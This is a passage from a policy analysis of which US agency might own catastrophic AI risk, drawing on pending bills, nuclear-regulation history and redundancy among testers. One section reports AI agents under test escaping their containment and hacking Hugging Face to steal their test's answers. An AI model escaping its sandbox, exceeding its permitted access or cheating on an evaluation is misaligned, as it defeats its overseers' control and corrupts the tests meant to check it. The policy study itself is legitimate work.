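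Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act to be the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, which would close the gap that export controls leave. Models would have to meet government standards. The regulator could also require a company to limit how fast its models' abilities grow, or the resources used to develop them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues believe these powers would allow the regulator to ban fully automated AI research.

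Who does the testing may matter as much as what the law requires. In September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas he had heard, and wanted the law to require them at every company. Private evaluators can pay higher salaries than the government and hire faster. But evaluators have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology commented on a different proposal that also relied on private assessors. It said the assessor industry would have to be built from scratch, and thought government testing could be faster and more independent because there were only about five developers to watch.

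The same comments include a warning that applies to all three bills. A requirement to pass a test before release is only as effective as the centre's capacity to keep up with new models. A regulator with $10 million a year would either delay every release or approve most of them with little scrutiny. The 2005 asteroid law is a worrying precedent because it expanded NASA's task without a matching increase in funding.

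The institute also argued that liability, or having to pay for severe harm, would give a company's other obligations consequences, but that it is the hardest part to turn into a workable standard. The SAFE AI Act tries to set such a standard by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Such a rule could make companies more careful about moderate harms, but it would do less to prevent the largest ones, because a catastrophe could cost far more than any company is worth and might leave no court to award damages.

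The SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If it became law on 3 January 2027, the first day of the new session of Congress, those measures would start in July 2028. Some of the people Hashim and colleagues describe think that recursive self-improvement could arrive by the summer of 2027. That forecast may well be wrong, but if it is right, a regulator that needs 18 months to hire evaluators and write standards would be too late.

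None of the bills is likely to pass in its present form, because this Congress ends in early January and unfinished bills lapse with it. The sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which will be friendlier. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, in an election in which many voters cared about AI. Those majorities could bring any of the three bills to a vote in the House. If Trump vetoed one, overriding him would take about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. By early December, only one Republican had sponsored or cosponsored any of the bills in its current version.

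## Whether AI could get a lasting owner, and whether one owner is the right aim

The earlier cases give some reason to expect that the United States will eventually put somebody in charge of catastrophic AI risk. The argument from precedent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Similar causes were at work before Washington chose an owner for asteroid impact, pandemics and the Year 2000 computer fault. They included near misses, expert warnings, persistent legislators and critical audits.
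2. Those causes are present for AI, or soon will be.
3. The obstacles to an AI owner are no stronger than the obstacles to the earlier ones.
4. The United States will therefore probably designate an owner for catastrophic AI risk.

The first premise is true, but it supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because it rests on only three hazards, all of which got owners. The conclusion is also modest, because a designated owner may not last. The White House pandemic office, for example, lost its staff.

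### Whether the causes are present

The table applies the causes from the earlier comparison to AI as things stood in early December 2026.

| Possible cause | For AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | Absent | No AI system has caused a catastrophe by escaping control |
| Near miss | Present | AI agents broke into another company in July |
| Experts made it measurable | Absent | Legal thresholds measure computing power, not danger |
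| Legislator wrote a duty into law | Disputed | Congress has bills but has not passed them |
| Critical audit | Disputed | Outsiders have investigated a company, not a responsible agency |
| Able and willing agency | Disputed | The testing centre has relevant skills but little money |
| Low cost, no organized opponent | Absent | A regulator could delay very valuable products |

Fewer of the seven causes seem to be present for AI than for asteroids, for which five were clearly present. But only two were clearly present for the Year 2000 fault, and President Clinton still gave it a powerful council. The number of causes is therefore a poor guide, and it is better to look at the evidence for each.

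The near miss came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the environment meant to contain them. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to their test. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes it as the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and carrying out a whole attack without its developer intending it. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, and published an account on 16 July. OpenAI found no evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July.

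Some security experts had said that governments would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", and Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, asked whether the OpenAI incident was that event. The comparison is less encouraging than it sounds, because nuclear power had already had a dedicated regulator for four years when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979. The accident led to stricter operator training and at least two resident inspectors at each plant, but it did not produce a new owner for the risk.

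By 23 July, within days of that month's attack, members of Congress had proposed giving three different federal agencies part of the responsibility for AI risk, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that had escaped control. A House bill on independent audits would have the Commerce Department accredit the auditors. Senator Mark Warner wanted developers to submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before release.

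Warner made his proposal before OpenAI disclosed the attack, and the first draft of the FRONTIER Act was even older, so news of the attack cannot have inspired all of these proposals. It may have won them more support, much as Kingdon would expect.

Congress was also slow to turn attention into law. On 17 September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Two days earlier, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

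The White House moved faster, with its September order and the Super Intelligence Force. The attack probably contributed, although the administration's attitude had been changing since the announcement of Mythos. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI, told Kahn and Forlini that the attack might not lead to regulation by itself, but it followed other events that had alarmed American regulators.

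Klonick (2026) reads the attack more sceptically, arguing in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that its real lesson is how self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher, suspected that OpenAI's own controls had failed. The disagreement affects who should own the risk. If the cause was careless security, an existing cybersecurity agency could demand stronger protections. But if capable AI systems tend to escape even from careful developers, the risk needs an owner that understands how the models behave and has the power to stop a company from running one.

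Audits have done less for AI than they did for asteroids. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one contractor spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. OpenAI could redact what they wrote, though METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. The work was valuable, but it examined a company that had let the investigators in, whereas the asteroid audits examined a federal body with a target to meet.

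A congressional inquiry might come closer. In July, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) called the attack a "historic inflection point" and urged Congress to investigate. According to The Decoder, METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. The nuclear industry was late to learn the value of sharing incident information. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official history, malfunctions like the one at Three Mile Island had already happened at other plants, but nobody had collected the information and passed it on.

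In a Quinnipiac poll, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). People can want guardrails without supporting a particular agency, a budget or a delay to products they use. Still, politicians can hardly claim not to know what voters think about AI, though they perhaps could about disaster prevention.

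### A rich industry with a stake in the rules

No company made money from leaving asteroids alone, but AI developers stand to gain or lose a great deal from the decisions of an agency that owned AI risk. They therefore have reason to fight such an agency or to shape it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". He believed that leading developers wanted complicated rules that their smaller rivals could not follow.

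Companies might also prefer to supervise themselves. In July the White House was reviewing a proposal for a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers police their own industry. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested a similar body, in which participation would be voluntary until the safety tests proved reliable. Such a body could hire quickly and pay well, but the companies it supervised would fund it.

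The best reply is that an industry will accept supervision if it needs something from the government badly enough. In 1957, private insurers would insure a nuclear reactor for up to $60 million, far less than a serious accident might cost. General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a power station unless the government provided more cover. Senator Clinton Anderson wanted the Atomic Energy Commission, which then oversaw nuclear power, to hold public hearings on every reactor application and publish its safety advisers' reports. The commission disliked both ideas, but Anderson attached them to the bill to provide the extra cover, and the commission accepted them rather than endanger the bill.

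AI companies might make a similar bargain for limits on their liability, or for one national rule in place of many state ones. But the three main bills leave stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim and colleagues. That protects people if Congress passes a weak bill, but it removes the concession that companies probably wanted most. The reply therefore shows that industry opposition can be overcome, but not that Congress has anything left to trade.

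### The Atomic Energy Commission, promoter and regulator

The federal government also wants AI to succeed. Trump's stated aim for the Super Intelligence Force was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). An owner that has to promote a technology may overlook its dangers. For 20 years, the United States made one agency responsible for both promoting nuclear power and managing its risks.

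The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the Atomic Energy Commission the jobs of building weapons, encouraging private nuclear power and protecting the public from it. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission history describes these jobs as "in many respects inseparable and incompatible".

The conflict appeared almost immediately. In 1956 a group of companies applied to build an advanced reactor near Detroit and Toledo. The commission's safety advisers concluded that nobody yet had enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the application was under review, the chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony. The commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the companies settle the safety questions before operating the reactor. One commissioner, Harold Vance, admitted that they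 would not ordinarily do this, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program". The commission refused the governor of Michigan's request for the advisers' report.

The commissioners cared about safety, and their staff wrote careful regulations and sometimes imposed requirements that the industry opposed. But the commissioners could see whether companies were building reactors, whereas safety was largely a matter of judgement, and they found it easier to assume that scientists would solve the safety problems later.

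Congressional staff considered separating the two roles soon after the Detroit case but advised against it, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people for an agency that only regulated. The combined commission survived until 1974. By then it had lost public trust through disputes over emergency cooling systems, radiation limits and nuclear waste.

The budget also favored development over regulation. In fiscal year 1969, regulation received $9 million of the $239 million that the commission devoted to developing and regulating civilian reactors. By 1974 it received $54 million of $386 million. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) called the regulatory division "weak and undernourished". This was a fair description compared with development funding, but the division had been catching up. The committee's figures imply that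 spending on regulation rose from about $87,000 to $219,000 per nuclear plant, including planned plants.

Supporters and critics of nuclear power could both back the split, for opposite reasons. Critics wanted a tougher regulator, while President Nixon, facing an energy crisis, wanted an agency that would focus on licensing plants and presumably do it faster. No single disaster caused the split. President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened on 19 January 1975.

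Separating the roles did not prevent a serious accident, since Three Mile Island followed four years later, but it did create a lasting owner. The new commission survived an effort to dismantle it in the early 1980s, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). One likely reason is that a utility cannot run a reactor without a licence. The industry would complain if the office that issues licences lost all its staff, whereas almost nobody with influence suffered when the pandemic office emptied. Among the AI bills, the MONITOR Act would create the same incentive to keep an office staffed, because it would require approval before release. Under a law that only lets officials block dangerous models, every model could be released if the office had no staff.

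The same dependence gives companies a reason to want a quick and lenient regulator. In 2025 Trump ordered the nuclear commission to put reactor safety first and also to promote the adoption of nuclear technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's overhaul of Nuclear Regulatory Commission spurs fears of more delays*. He then fired one of its members, which no president had done since the commission opened.

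*How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lost more than 10% of its staff in a year and that the White House now reviews its draft rules. Officials from the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, sit on a board that is reorganizing the commission. Three current officials said the commission makes major decisions only with the consent of the department or the White House.

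In its defence, the administration says the commission had become too slow. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026), the commission has since approved construction of an advanced power plant and renewed another plant's licence in less than 12 months. Its chairman credits Trump's order and an earlier act of Congress. Faster licensing is a benefit if the reviews are as good as before, but accidents are so rare that it may take many years to find out.

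A new AI commission would have no guarantee of much more independence. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Trump could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, overturning a 91-year-old precedent, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The ruling lets presidents remove the heads of most independent regulators at will, although the court treated the Federal Reserve separately, as DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) reports.

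This does little to weaken the three AI bills, because they would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president could already fire. But the department also exists to promote American business, so the bills risk recreating the conflict of 1954, when the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. The best counterargument is that promotion gives officials a reason to care about safety, since an accident can turn the public against a whole industry. The Atomic Energy Commission had that reason too, but it still put off safety questions when answering them would have delayed a reactor.

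### A hazard that changes quickly and has no agreed measure

AI developers can release a much more capable model in the time it takes an agency to advertise for staff, whereas asteroids will not become more dangerous while Congress debates a budget. Only three months passed between the announcement of Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law.

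One reply is that Congress can give an office broad powers first and let it write detailed rules later. The government has shown that it can act fast. In June it imposed export controls after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on one of Anthropic's models, and it lifted the controls in less than three weeks. By then Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards and agreed to help develop a common scale for rating the severity of such failures. Nuclear regulation is also mildly encouraging, because Congress increased the regulators' budget faster than the industry planned new plants in the early 1970s, even though the number of reactor licences was doubling every two or three years.

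Congress can pass a budget faster than an agency can find people who understand the newest models. After the July attack, Representative Jay Obernolte called for more resources for the federal testing centre. Whitford (2026), in *Hugging Face hack shows need for strong US AI testing body*, quotes a White House official who agreed that the team would benefit from more resources but said hiring was difficult. In the 1950s, congressional staff gave nearly the same reason for advising against a separate nuclear regulator.

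The danger from AI is also harder to measure than the danger from an asteroid, which astronomers can describe by its size and orbit. The FRONTIER Act would use the amount of computing in a model's training, which shows roughly how much a developer has invested, but not whether the model would deceive its users or help someone make a weapon. No agreed test gives the chance that a model will escape its developer's control. There is also no proven remedy. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in Fortune (2026) that the best scientists and engineers still do not know how to prevent behaviour like that of the agents in July.

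The history of nuclear power suggests that a government can make an agency responsible for a risk before anyone has measured it. The Atomic Energy Commission had been licensing reactors for well over a decade by 1972, when it commissioned a study of the probability of a severe accident. The study, published in 1975, found the risk very small compared with that from fires or dam failures. Critics said it had missed many of the ways an accident could start. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

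An AI regulator could likewise begin with judgement, inspections and limits on what companies may do. But without a measure, it would be more dangerous for the same officials to both regulate and promote AI. Congress would struggle to tell a careful regulator from a compliant one, and the officials could easily assume that somebody will solve the safety problems in time.

These replies weaken the objections, but not enough to save the third premise. The asteroid office needed only a willing NASA and a small budget. An AI owner with real authority would need Congress to impose burdens on a powerful industry, and the president to tolerate delays to a technology in which he wants the country to lead the world. Some agency will probably get the title, since a president can grant it by signing an order. It is much less certain that there will be a regulator that can stop a release and that keeps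 its staff under later presidents.

### The case for duplication

It is also debatable whether one owner is the right aim. The American political scientist Martin Landau, in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), defended the duplication and overlap that reformers usually try to remove from government. According to Lofgren, who writes a blog about buying weapons, Landau asked whether individually unreliable units can form a system as reliable as anyone could want. Engineers do this by adding backup parts. If each of two independent brakes fails one time in ten, both fail only one time in a hundred.

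For AI, this would mean having several bodies test the same models. Suppose each tester wrongly passes 10% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. The benefit then depends on how the government combines their verdicts.

| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One tester decides | 10% | 10% |
| Three testers, and any of them can block | 0.1% | 27.1% |
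| Three testers, and two must agree to block | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three testers, and a company needs only one approval | 27.1% | 0.1% |

If one tester's approval is enough, having several testers is worse than having one, because a company can keep asking until one says yes. A government that wants the benefit of several testers therefore needs a rule for settling disagreements and someone to enforce it.

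The mistakes also have to be independent. In 1975 a technician using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to cable insulation. The fire nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, including systems meant to back each other up. AI testers could also fail together if they used the same methods or relied on the same information from the developer. If 2% of dangerous models could fool every tester, at least 2% would be released no matter how many testers checked them.

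Landau's argument does not justify how Washington divided AI in late 2026, because each body had a different part of the job and none could take over if another failed. Congress used duplication more deliberately in 1974. The Nixon administration's bill would have left the nuclear regulator dependent on the promoters' staff or outside contractors for safety research. The Senate committee gave the regulator its own researchers so that it could check the promoters' claims.

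### Leaving AI to sector regulators

Another alternative is to have no AI owner and let each existing regulator handle AI in its own field. The Food and Drug Administration would cover AI in medical devices, the Federal Aviation Administration AI in aircraft, and bank regulators AI in lending. These agencies already have statutes, inspectors and experience of what goes wrong in their industries. A new AI office would have to gain that experience in every industry, and might write one rule for hospitals and airlines that suited neither. Livermore gives the general point some support, because he considers established agencies with large mandates relatively well placed to notice and meet needs in traditional areas of regulation.

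Sector regulators can also reduce the damage from an AI system without knowing where it came from. A bank that is hard to hack is better protected whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign government or a rogue AI agent. A British rule similarly requires new transformers to withstand solar storms.

But the July attack began inside a developer's own testing environment, before the newer of the two models involved was on sale. No hospital, airline or bank was using the newer model, so their regulators had no reason to inspect it. Peter Wallich, who used to work for Britain's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most existing AI regulation does not cover models that companies use internally. Livermore's favourable view of established agencies does not extend to catastrophic risks. Sector regulators are a good choice for handling most of AI's everyday harms, but relying on them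 alone would leave no agency responsible for loss of control.

The best argument for making one body answerable is that somebody has to notice the gaps. When two testers disagree about a dangerous model, or when nobody has tested it, the head of that body cannot blame another agency. The Atomic Energy Commission shows the danger of giving such a body every task, especially promoting the technology. The body could be responsible for the whole risk while others tested models independently and sector regulators kept their own powers, as long as it made the final decision on whether a model was too dangerous to run. This arrangement would be less tidy and cost more than having a single agency do everything, but it would keep most of the benefit Landau saw in duplication.

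### Telling four outcomes apart

Very different arrangements can look alike when they are first announced. In September, Graham (2026) wrote in *Trump wants an 'AI Force.' What would that actually look like?* that the president had offered few details about the force's mission, authority or place in government. When Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force two weeks later, he still had not said what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). By December it had a charter, leaders and deadlines, which made it a working task force, though it could still become something else.

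| Outcome | Closest precedent | What it could do about a dangerous model | Signs that it is forming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory regulator | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Forbid a company to release or run it | A law that imposes a duty, reserved funds and permanent inspectors |
| Coordinating office | OPPR under Biden | Ask agencies with legal powers to use them | A permanent director and regular meetings, but no power over companies |
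| Temporary task force | Year 2000 council | Press agencies and companies while the president supports it | A final report, and no plans for staff afterwards |
| Name without staff | OPPR in late 2025 | Nothing | A vacant directorship and missed reports |

Some useful evidence should arrive early in 2027. The new Congress meets on 3 January, and committee votes on the reintroduced bills would be stronger evidence than further outlines. The Super Intelligence Force's report is due by 12 February, around when the president normally sends Congress his budget request. If the report gives a named agency the duty to reduce catastrophic risk, and the budget request includes far more than the testing centre's $10 million, a permanent body is probably forming. A report that describes the risks but includes no request for money would suggest that the task force is about to close.

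After that, the number of permanent staff will be more informative than titles, because a coordinating office that borrows its employees can empty in months, as OPPR did. If one department both promotes and regulates AI, the share of its AI budget that goes to regulation will show which job it puts first. The fifth condition, survival, won't be tested until another president takes office, normally in January 2029.

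A regulator should also be able to refuse a company something it badly wants. Export officials came close to this in June, when they forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, though they had no duty to consider catastrophic risk. The United States would have a working AI regulator, under whatever name, if officials with that duty blocked a model from a company the president favoured, gave their reasons in public and kept their jobs.
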